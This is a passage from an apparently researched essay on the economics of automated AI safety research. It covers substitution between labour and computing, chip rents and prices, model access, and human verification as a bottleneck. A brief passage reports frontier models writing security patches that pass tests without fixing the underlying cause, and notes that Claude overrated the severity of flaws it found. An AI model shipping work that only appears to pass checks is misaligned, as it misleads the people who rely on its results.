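Whitfill and Wu helped write the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and computing each research team gets, then compare the teams' progress. Using agents as the labour would make this experiment cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

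Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, also propose random computing budgets. They guess that computing accounts for 59 to 75 per cent of research spending at leading AI companies. If the share is two-thirds, a hundredfold fall in the price of labour would cut the cost of research by 33 per cent when σ is 0, 51 per cent when σ is ½, 78 per cent when σ is 1 and 97 per cent when σ is 2. So even without a floor, the cost of research could fall much less than the price of labour.

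### Tasks that agents cannot do

Labour consists of many tasks, and agents may make some of them almost free while others still need people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls the tasks that limit overall output "weak links". These are tasks within one production process, whereas the weakest-link goods discussed earlier depend on contributions from separate parties.

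Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while the output of all the others stayed the same. Total output would be multiplied by

[1/(1−s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

where *s* is the share of total spending that goes to those tasks. Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another, and the formula applies when it is below 1. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy. If σ is ½, unlimited software would therefore raise GDP by only about 2 per cent, because the economy would still need everything else. If machines could do without limit all the work that people now do at a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, output would rise by 50 per cent. At σ = 1 the gain would be infinite in both cases.

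Suppose that coding and running experiments account for 60 per cent of the cost of a safety project and σ is ½. An unlimited supply of both would multiply output by 2.5 if people did no more of the other tasks than before. If people instead moved the time they had spent on coding and experiments to the other tasks, they would do 2.5 times as much of those, and output would be 6.25 times its original level.

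Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this movement of staff. With unlimited AI labour, a fixed staff could produce at most

[1/(1−α)]^(1/(1−σ))

times what it produces alone, where α is the share of research tasks that AI can do. With Tadepalli's main value for σ, 0.61, the limit is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90 per cent. Extending agents to more tasks therefore achieves far more than making them cheaper at tasks they already do. But 0.61 comes from a model of the whole economy rather than from observations of AI research. Over Tadepalli's full range for σ, from 0 to 0.83, the limit with half the tasks automated runs from 2 to 59 times.

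Some historical evidence suggests that the range of tasks machines can do matters most. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, American businesses would have lost at least 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023. The estimate drops to 57 per cent if tasks are harder to substitute for one another than Jones and Tonetti assume. It also relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines took over and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

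Tadepalli mainly asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without additional chips or staff. In 80 per cent of the simulations, the amount of work that agents get out of each chip was a tighter limit than the range of tasks they can do. Agents need computing too, so the price of labour in the cost formula partly depends on the price of chips. But Tadepalli explicitly leaves out the computing that experiments need, so the paper cannot show how much that would limit research once labour was cheap.

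The quality of automated work can also limit research. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task can spoil the whole product. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Suppose a researcher has 40 hours for four tasks, each of which takes 20 hours to do perfectly. If ten hours on a task produce a quality of 0.5, splitting the time evenly gives the project a score of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. Agents then take over two of the tasks and also do them at a quality of 0.5. The researcher now has time to do the other two perfectly, which raises the score to 0.25. After that, the score can rise only if the agents do better work.

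Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise workers' incomes, because it makes the tasks that people still do more valuable. A funder might therefore have to pay more for an hour of an experienced researcher's time as agents get cheaper.

The gains from automation also depend on the order of the tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), models work as a sequence of steps. They show that it can be worth giving AI a step that people do better if AI also does the neighbouring steps, so the gains are larger when the steps suited to AI are next to each other. The August study fits this pattern, since its agents handled everything from reading the literature to measuring the result. A project that needs a person's judgement after every step would gain less, even if agents could do just as many of its steps.

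### Which safety work needs large experiments

For some safety research, the cost that would remain if labour were free is too low to matter. Suppose a researcher earning $150 an hour spends eight hours on a small-model study and uses one chip at $3 an hour. Labour costs $1,200 and computing costs $24, so free labour would reduce the total by 98 per cent even if σ is zero. If the same researcher instead spends a 40-hour week supervising a run that uses $63,000 of computing, free labour would save 9 per cent when σ is zero and 17 per cent when it is ½.

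Theoretical work needs even less computing, because it may need no experiments. Researchers can also design an evaluation and test it on small models with very little computing, although running the finished version on a frontier model takes more and requires access to the model. Large experiments are harder to avoid when researchers want to know whether a training method still works in a commercial model, or how a model behaves when it is more capable than any before it. A small model may not have the failure they want to study.

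The best evidence on how often research needs large experiments comes from work on capabilities. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with eight high-end chips, or with no more computation than it took to train the 2019 model GPT-2. This estimate counts only the experiments reported in the original papers, so it leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that an idea holds up at scale.

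Computing requirements are also growing. Barnett found that, excluding innovations that needed almost no computing, the computing used per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing a dollar buys rose only about 1.3-fold. The computing for a typical innovation therefore nearly doubled in cost each year, which could offset much of the saving from cheap labour.

Small experiments can also give a misleading idea of a method's value. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a factor of about 77 at the scale of large models in 2017. They attribute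 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits depend on scale, and the switch to the transformer is by far the larger of these.

These findings are compatible. According to Barnett, the researchers who invented the transformer trained all the models in their original paper on one machine with eight chips. This small experiment was enough to discover the transformer, but not to show how much it would eventually be worth. The same may be true of safety methods. The methods from the August study also worked on somewhat larger models, but the method that Anthropic tried on a commercial model in April brought no clear benefit. Neither study shows how often methods developed on small models also work on frontier models.

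### Whether labour can replace experiments

Plentiful labour might change how people do research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that many capable agents could design better experiments, run them on a smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early. Agents could also make the algorithms more efficient, so that the same chips could run more experiments, and look for kinds of progress that need few experiments.

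The cost formula already allows for some substitution of labour for computing. When σ is ½, cheap labour cuts the computing needed for a unit of research by up to half. Forethought argues that σ must be higher than ½. Economists tend to find more substitution over long periods than short ones, possibly because firms gradually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Forethought suggests that fast agents could make that adjustment in days or weeks.

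Forethought also points out that if σ = ½, with equal weights on labour and computing and a fixed amount of computing, an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could at most double the speed of progress. Forethought finds this implausible and thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, which would raise the maximum speed-up to at least 32 times. A limit of two does seem too low, given how many ways there are to save computing. But the proposed range rests on informal reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought presents the piece as a rough note. It also warns that existing estimates of σ come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so nobody knows whether the formula works for a thousandfold change.

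Forethought also replies to the claim that near-frontier experiments are indispensable. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of chips, so the number of such experiments anyone could run fell, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good argument against a σ of zero. It is weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the measured improvement came from larger training budgets, which made a few existing ideas more valuable, rather than from a steady supply of new ideas.

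Today's agents are not especially good at saving compute. The models in Epoch AI's test wasted some compute on near-identical reruns, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study dropped their most ambitious ideas too soon, after small tests. Better agents may avoid these mistakes. Agents can already make do with small experiments when people set the problem up well, as in the August study.

The objection is therefore persuasive for failures that researchers can reproduce in small models. It is less persuasive when they need to know whether a result holds at full scale, because testing that takes at least one large run. Suppose a project now needs ten large runs at $63,000 each, and agents can use small models to settle everything except the final test. The cost of large runs would fall from $630,000 to $63,000, but additional agents could not reduce it further. If the next generation of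 models needs five times as much computing per run, at the same price for computing, the final test alone will cost $315,000.

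## Who gains when computing power and model access stay scarce

The $315,000 for that final test goes to whoever rents out the chips. Some of it pays for electricity, repairs and staff. The rest is *rent*, the economic term for what the owner of a scarce input earns above the amount needed to keep it in use. If a chip costs $1 an hour to run and its owner charges $3, the rent is $2 an hour.

Cheaper labour can increase the rent that owners of scarce chips collect. Suppose many buyers have projects worth $10,000 each, and every project needs $5,000 of labour and 1,000 chip-hours. If there are too few chips for all the projects, buyers bid the price up to $5 per chip-hour, where none of them gains from going ahead. If agents then do the labour for $400, each buyer can pay up to $9.60 per chip-hour. Competition raises the price to that level, so the chip owners receive the whole saving. If manufacturers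 could quickly add enough chips to keep the price at $5, the buyers would keep the saving.

Anyone with the model and a spare chip can start another copy of an agent, so the lasting rents go to chip owners and model owners.

### Owning what an idea needs

The economist David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) examines why inventors so often earn less than their imitators. One case is EMI, a British music and electronics company that brought the CT scanner to American hospitals in 1973 and had left the business within about eight years. Hospitals that bought a scanner also needed training and repairs, which competitors such as General Electric already provided. Teece called such things *complementary assets*. When an idea is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, unless those assets are widely available at a low price.

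A published safety method is easy to copy, but to use it on a frontier model, a developer needs access to the model and enough computing power to retrain it. If a charity pays agents to find a better way to train models not to deceive, most of the financial gain goes to the few companies that can apply the method, because it makes their assets more valuable. The public still benefits from safer models, so the charity has not wasted its money.

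Developers therefore have a reason to welcome outside safety research and even help pay for it. They can also decide which of that research is applied to their models.

### What computing has cost

*The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of a one-year contract for an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most observers had expected prices to fall because newer, more efficient chips were arriving. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing, but it also arranges some rentals itself, so it has an interest in an active market. A longer series in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that the rise followed a long decline.

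| Period | Typical H100 contract, dollars an hour |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 |

By late November, renting an H100 cost $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Three newer Nvidia chips, which do more work per hour, cost $6.88 (H200), $9.52 (B200) and $10.85 (B300). These figures are not directly comparable with the contract prices, and measures of the same chip's price can differ considerably. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge* (2026) put actual H100 transactions at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53.

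The market for newer chips had begun to cool by then. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) lists three signs. SpaceX, which rents out chips on a large scale, cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's latest generation from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. An index of actual deals showed the price of the B300 down 24 per cent since mid-October. *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the reply from Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, that only deployments of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper and that some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk has a commercial interest in saying so, but if it is true, small experiments are becoming cheaper while tests at full scale are not.

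Chip owners are only one of the businesses in the supply chain that could earn rent. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel and Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimates that a megawatt of computing usually costs an AI company $10–15 million a year, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. SpaceX noticed the difference and charged Anthropic and Google $25–40 million. A few years ago, chip makers took nearly all the profit, while AI companies sold their models at a loss. Memory makers earned little from AI at first but are now raising their prices quickly.

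Anthropic's margin also has to cover the cost of developing its models, so not all of it is rent in the sense of unearned income. Dylan Patel thinks customers still get more value from the models than the developers do.

### Do smarter models make chips more expensive?

Dwarkesh Patel argues that the price of computing could rise much further. If one H100 could run the equivalent of a human software engineer, its work would be worth more than $250,000 a year at current wages. That was 15 times the cost of renting the chip when he wrote, and is about ten times the late-November price. Companies would bid for chips as long as the work was worth more than the rent, and manufacturers could not quickly increase supply. He answers the objection that millions of extra engineers would make each one less valuable by saying that economists generally reject the same argument about skilled immigrants,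 whose arrival also creates new work.

The most advanced chips require machines that only ASML makes, and those machines require mirrors from Carl Zeiss. In the interview, the two Patels work out that $6 billion spent on chip factories could support more than $1 trillion of AI revenue over five years, before the cost of data centres, power and research. Despite those potential returns, Dylan Patel expects only about 100 of ASML's machines in 2030, because each supplier is waiting to be convinced that demand will last.

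Expensive computing would also help the owners of the best models. Suppose a task takes the same amount of computing on a weak model and a strong one. The weak model's developer adds a fee of $1 to the cost of computing, and the strong model's developer adds $3. When the computing costs $1, the strong model is twice as expensive, at $4 against $2. When the computing costs $20, it is only about 10 per cent more expensive, at $23 against $21, so more customers will choose it. Economists call this the Alchian–Allen effect.

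One objection from readers of Dwarkesh Patel's essay is that he confuses the value of a chip's work with the chip's price. This seems right, because the price depends on the least valuable use that still gets a chip. For example, software engineering might be able to use 60 of 100 chips, at a value of $250,000 each, while the next-best use is worth $30,000 per chip and could absorb the other 40. All 100 chips would then rent for $30,000. The price would jump towards $250,000 only if software engineering could use all 100.

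Another reader notes that immigrants are consumers as well as workers, and AI agents are not, so the comparison with immigration may not hold. The reader who distinguished value from price doubts it too, because companies can copy AI workers immediately, while people take years to move into new specialities. That reader also cites Bitcoin mining, where adding machines does not increase the total reward, so the income per machine falls until it barely covers electricity and wear. But when miners could not get enough machines, the profits went to the companies that made them. The reader therefore considers the limit on supply the best part of the argument, and thinks it would hold without any assumption about engineers' wages.

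Dylan Patel, who is as optimistic about demand as anyone, expects most computing to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027. His forecast implies that prices might double at most, far less than a fifteenfold rise. Data-centre operators usually need a signed contract from a customer before they can borrow to build, which gives the customer bargaining power.

AI agents also run on chips, so more expensive computing should make AI labour more expensive. If both prices rose fifteenfold, an agent-hour would cost $60 instead of $4, and the largest sample training run described earlier would cost $945,000 instead of $63,000. The agent would still cost less than a human researcher at $150 an hour, but the research would be expensive.

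Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions in 2026. In Parekh's example, the cost of renting a B200 rose by 48 per cent between late August and late November, while Anthropic's token prices fell by 49 per cent. Developers may have found ways to get more tokens out of each chip, accepted lower margins, or sold more of their cheaper models. One person who replied to Dwarkesh Patel predicted something similar, arguing that the computing needed for a given quality of output falls faster than the price of computing rises.

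This divergence makes agents cheaper and experiments more expensive. In the full run from Anthropic's August study in which each agent keeps a chip throughout, the agents cost $960 and the chips $720. With those price changes, the agents would cost $490 and the chips $1,066. The total would fall by only 7 per cent, and computing's share of it would rise from 43 to 69 per cent.

### Does safety funding just enrich chip owners?

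If chips are scarce, a charity that spends more on experiments may simply push up their price. How much it does so depends on its size. Let *s* be the share of all computing that safety researchers buy, and *g* the proportional increase in their spending. At the old price, total demand would rise by *s·g*. The price then has to rise by some proportion *p* until supply and demand match again. With η for the elasticity of supply (the percentage rise in the amount supplied when the price goes up by one per cent) and ε for the elasticity of demand, this happens when

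η·p = s·g − ε·p

which gives

p = s·g / (η + ε)

If safety research uses 1 per cent of computing power and the elasticities of supply and demand add up to 1, doubling the safety research budget raises the price of computing power by about 1 per cent. The 1 per cent share is a guess, but the price rise would be small for any plausible share. If commercial buyers doubled their spending instead, the price would roughly double.

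The table shows the most pessimistic case for supply, in which nobody can produce more of the input. Demand has an elasticity of 1, and safety funders double their spending in each row.

| Safety's share of demand | Rise in price | Extra amount that safety researchers get |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 100% | None |

In the top row, suppose that all buyers together spend $10 billion a year on computing, including $100 million for safety. If the safety budget doubles, the extra $100 million all goes to chip owners as rent, because they supply no additional chips. Yet safety researchers get 98 per cent more computing, because the slightly higher price leads other buyers to use 1 per cent less. The funder can therefore gain computing for safety research even when all the new money goes to chip owners.

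The fear is justified only if safety researchers buy a large share of the input. In the bottom row, where they are the only buyers, they pay twice as much for the same amount as before.

Demand for computing may respond less to price than the example assumes. SemiAnalysis calls it "relatively inelastic (for now)", because customers believe AI tools are worth several times what they cost. If the two elasticities add up to only 0.2, doubling the safety budget raises the price by about 5 per cent, which is still a minor loss.

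Commercial demand is a much bigger problem for a funder with a fixed budget. The cost of a B200 rose 48 per cent in three months for reasons unrelated to safety spending, so a given sum bought about a third less computing.

The calculation also assumes that anyone who pays the going price can get a chip, which was often untrue in early 2026. Providers of on-demand chips change their prices only occasionally, so they ran out when demand surged. SemiAnalysis found that half the providers it asked couldn't supply even 64 chips, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. AI companies were signing four- or five-year contracts and paying part of the money upfront. A university that needs a few dozen chips for a month can't compete on those terms, even if the hourly price is reasonable. The later price cuts for small clusters suggest that this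 shortage has eased.

### Who can use the best models

Chips have many owners, and most will rent to anyone who pays. Closed models, however, are available only through services that their developers authorise, according to *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (Ornn Data, 2026). If a developer refuses access, a researcher cannot get the same model from a competitor.

Safety researchers need models both as automated researchers and as objects of study, and access differs between these two uses.

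Outsiders can pay to use strong models fairly easily, as Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI did for their tests. But customers don't always get the developers' best models. Dylan Patel complained that OpenAI was not releasing a model called Astra, that Anthropic was withholding what many took to be its next Mythos model, and that restrictions on the existing Mythos kept customers from using it for some technical work, such as making models run more efficiently. He also said that the trading firm Jane Street, which sponsors the podcast, has an exclusive contract for an especially fast version of GPT-5.6. These are an analyst's remarks, not the developers' published terms, and some are out of date. For example, OpenAI released a later version of Astra in November.

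Studying a model is harder from outside the organisation that developed it. A customer sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, so they can test how often the model gives bad advice. But they can't examine the *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, or trace what happens inside the model as it answers. They can retrain it only if the developer sells that service, and only in the ways the service permits.

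In Anthropic's August study, the agent that improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 worked for about 60 hours, which would have cost an outsider about $240 at the study's rate. But no outsider could have run the experiment without Anthropic's permission, because the early version was never for sale.

Developers can have good reasons to withhold a model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the earlier version of Astra after it performed poorly in internal safety tests. This is frustrating for outside researchers, since a powerful model that fails its safety tests is the kind they would most like to study. A developer can keep such a model from the public and still share it with some independent researchers, so sharing it with none of them is a separate decision.

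### Open-weight models as a substitute

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable chips can run, inspect and retrain these *open-weight models*. The best of them are some months behind the best closed models. A researcher who can wait that long may not need a closed developer's permission.

Open-weight models are also cheap. In *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, Ornn Data, which sells price data for computing, compared eleven open-weight and eight closed models at similar scores on a general index of ability. The cheapest suitable open-weight model typically completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. This advantage did not hold at every score, and no open model matched the best closed ones. About 20 companies offered the same weights for several popular open models, so no single owner could charge much for access. Prices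 for the same model still varied by a factor of 1.8 to 5.6, partly because the services differ in reliability and speed.

Open models are good enough for much of the safety research described so far, including most of the August study and LASR-Callum's test of training on ethical advice.

Open models are a poorer substitute when the task is very hard or the question concerns one particular closed model. According to one reply to Dwarkesh Patel, a thousand copies of an open model will fail on many tasks where ten copies of the best closed model succeed. Researchers also cannot establish whether a closed model used by millions of people has a flaw by studying an open one. If dangerous behaviour first appears in the most capable systems, a delay of some months means outsiders begin work on it only after the developer has been running such a system for that long.

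Open models also depend on scarce computing. Dylan Patel estimates that the leading Chinese developers, which make many of the best open models, mostly have 100 to 200 megawatts each, while Anthropic will have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026. He does not think the difference has mattered much so far. That may change because new American rules prevent Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres. EconoTimes reports that the developer Z.AI may have to postpone a model expected in November until 2027. Parekh notes that the same rules could make more chips available in the United States. Computing might then become cheaper for outside researchers there, while open models fall further behind.

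Chip makers have a commercial interest in open models, because people who get a model for free still need chips to run it. Nvidia bought Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing open models, in September 2026. In Teece's terms, Nvidia owns the complementary asset, chips, and gains when models are free. This gives open-weight models a wealthy supporter whose interests differ from those of the closed developers.

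### When the owner does the safety work

Concentrated ownership might reduce the shortfall in safety research. A developer that controls much of the world's computing power and serves most AI customers gets far more of the benefit when AI becomes safer than one with a small market share. It would also lose far more if an accident turned governments against AI. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take 40 to 50 per cent of all new computing power in 2027, up from about 30 per cent in 2026. In the logarithmic case described earlier (ε = 1), a developer whose share of the total benefit rose from 5 to 20 per cent would do four times as much safety research if its costs stayed the same.

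But scarcity also raises the developer's own costs. When it uses a megawatt of computing for safety experiments, it gives up the other uses of that megawatt. If it pays $12.5 million a year for the computing and could earn $50 million by serving customers, the real cost of the experiments is $50 million. The developer could also use the megawatt to build a better model. Dylan Patel estimates that developers already devote about 60 per cent of their computing to research and training, and he expects that share to grow because they think a better model will eventually earn them more than today's sales.

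The two effects can cancel out. Suppose computing is the only cost of safety research, and a developer's spare computing used to be worth no more than the $12.5 million it paid. The developer's share of the benefit then rises fourfold, and so does the cost of using a megawatt for safety. With ε at 1, it does as much safety research as before. That amount is now 20 per cent of the efficient amount instead of 5 per cent, but only because the higher value of computing elsewhere has cut the efficient amount by three-quarters.

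## Human checking as a scarce input

Somebody has to decide whether an automated result is right before anyone relies on it. Manufacturers can eventually make more chips, but the experienced researchers who can check results take years to train. Suppose that one method in five works, as in the earlier example. If the available testers can handle ten methods a week, they will approve about two a week, whether the agents propose fifty or five thousand. Better agents would help by proposing a smaller share of bad methods. If four in five worked, the same testers would approve about eight a week.

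### Two cost curves

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents a theory of the whole economy based on this limit. The core model gives each task *i* two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w·t(i) / S

Catalini and colleagues rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. *K* is the amount of computing, adjusted for the knowledge available to agents, and *w* is the human wage. *S* is the experience of the people who check, and *t* is the feedback latency, or how long it takes to learn whether a result is sound. A programming error may show up in milliseconds and a bad investment only after years. They count the wait as a cost even if the expert does little during it, because whoever approved the result remains responsible for it.

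Agents can do a task affordably if automating it costs less than *w*. People can check it affordably if verifying it costs less than *B*, the most anyone will pay for the check. The *verifiable share* is the proportion of tasks that meet both conditions. The *measurability gap* is the proportion that agents can do affordably minus the proportion that people can check affordably.

Suppose the wage is $150 an hour, *S* is 1 and the budget is $600 a task. People can then afford to check any task whose result becomes clear within four hours. If latencies are spread evenly from zero to ten hours and are unrelated to how hard a task is to automate, that covers 40 per cent of tasks.

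| Situation | Agents can do | People can check | Both | Agents can do but people can't check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30% | 40% | 12% | 18% |
| More computing | 90% | 40% | 36% | 54% |
| More computing, half the experience | 90% | 20% | 18% | 72% |

More computing triples the share of work that is both automated and reliable, but can never raise it above 40 per cent. The measurability gap rises from −10 to 50 percentage points. At first the gap is a poor guide to danger, because it is negative even though 18 per cent of all tasks are already ones that agents can do and nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues recognise this and treat the last column as the source of the risk.

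The bottom row illustrates the "missing junior loop". People learn to check work by doing routine work themselves, so if agents take it over, there will be fewer experienced checkers later. Practice on simulated tasks could replace some of the lost experience.

All of this is theory. Catalini and colleagues assume the wage, the budget and the growth of computing, and do not estimate how the cost of verifying has changed in any field. In their model, the gap widens largely because computing lowers the cost of automating but not the cost of verifying. They cite a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, which is consistent with a missing junior loop but doesn't measure anyone's ability to check.

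If AI could also do the checking, both costs would fall. Catalini and colleagues reply that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work. Suppose 10 per cent of results are wrong. A checker that misses 10 per cent of the errors leaves 1 per cent of all results wrong and undetected, while one that misses 80 per cent leaves 8 per cent. The worry is reasonable, but their model assumes that the overlap is large. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study noticed many of the papers' faults, so automated checking has some value, though how much probably varies a lot between kinds of research.

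### Who pays for a verdict

An hour of an expert's time is a private good. Two developers can't both use it, and the expert can refuse to work for anyone who doesn't pay. But once the expert's verdict is public, any number of developers can rely on it.

Suppose ten developers each test the same five methods at $2,000 a test to find the one that works. Together they spend $100,000. If one published its results and the other nine trusted them, those nine would save $90,000 in total. But the publisher would get none of that money and would be helping its competitors. So even if agents made new methods free and everyone shared them, the original shortfall could reappear in testing, because developers might share too few results showing which methods work.

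Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, make this argument about benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers, customers and regulators use to compare models. In their model, a producer captures only a fraction α of a benchmark's social value, and invests until

α × marginal social value = marginal cost

The efficient rule omits α but is otherwise the same, so the producer stops too early. As in the earlier model with constant elasticity, cheaper production would not raise the share of the efficient amount that the producer supplies.

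Benchmarks also become less useful over time. A question separates good models from better ones only if its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best models can do, and it stops measuring ability once its answer gets into training data. Models passed the human level on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within 18 months of its release. Funders therefore have to keep paying for new questions. Esposito and Zhang argue that this cost rises at an increasing rate as models improve, because fewer people can write questions that are hard enough.

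Their evidence comes from micro1, a company that supplies lawyers, doctors, engineers and financial professionals for AI training and evaluation. These experts earned on average 15 to 25 per cent more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was 35 to 50 per cent for those with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials, and close to zero for routine work. This is good evidence that difficult judgement is paid more. But a premium of 50 per cent is small compared with the fall in the price of research labour. The data also don't cover safety researchers specifically, and can't be used to estimate how many more experts would come forward if pay rose further.

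Esposito and Zhang call a frontier benchmark non-excludable, which is true of the published scores but not of the questions. They say the questions should stay secret while the benchmark is in use, and an owner who keeps them secret can charge developers to take the test. This income would reduce the shortfall, but it would come from the companies being tested, which want benchmarks that make their models look good. Esposito and Zhang recommend secret questions, published procedures, independent governance and sustained public funding.

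### Thirty-eight thousand possible flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses AI models to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the findings in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
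| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". It has reported 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws to maintainers without independent review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for unchecked findings.

The security company VulnCheck counts fewer fixes than Anthropic does. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's detailed public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The two companies' counts of reports almost agree, but 217 fixes is probably too low. VulnCheck's own *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 442 officially catalogued flaws attributable to Anthropic. *Glasswing*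 (2026), from the German site KIberblick, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly patch in their own products. Even on Anthropic's figures, though, maintainers have patched only about one reported flaw in eight.

The backlog is also growing. VulnCheck found that the number of candidates rose by 11,813 between early September and early November. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's count of patches rose by 208, from 421 in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Patches take time, so more will follow.

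Checking is still needed even though the outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, because a real bug may not matter, for example if attackers cannot reach the faulty code. Garrity compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Under a later scheme, Anthropic scans projects that opt in. The maintainers of one such project, curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that several totals fell in November because many reported findings duplicated the company's own.

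Agents can write patches too, but people then have to check them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to repair six serious, complex flaws under various conditions. The models rarely closed every route of attack without changing how the software behaved, and some patches passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and stronger models have since come out.

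Each report a maintainer reads leaves less time for others, but it is hard to keep anyone from sending one. Senders do not compensate the maintainer for that time. The work of writing a report used to limit how many were sent. Cheap agents remove that limit, so maintainers' attention can be overused even while verdicts remain undersupplied.

Testing AI models for dangerous behaviour is much like searching for software flaws. Agents can produce thousands of apparent failures, and people must decide which are real, which matter and what to do about them. Checking may be even harder for AI models. A security firm can often reproduce a software flaw by running an attack, but there may be no comparable way to establish that a model meant to deceive.

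The search for training methods is less similar. Every serious software flaw left unfixed gives attackers a way in, but a developer with 150 methods for reducing flattery needs only one or two good ones. It can rank them by score and have people check the best few, so a long list of unchecked methods does little harm. AI developers also have paid staff to do the checking, unlike many open-source projects.

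### Two submissions a month

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers before peer review, and its moderators are volunteers. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then only two years to almost double again, to 40,363. The papers submitted in September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support requests. From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

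闻乐 (2026) explains on a Chinese technology site that a rejected paper still counts towards the limit because moderators have already spent time on it. The limit therefore rations moderators' time rather than space on the website, but it treats important and trivial papers alike. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on moderators' available time rather than on how much science people do. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by having different co-authors submit their papers.

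Another preprint site, SocArXiv, turned away papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026).

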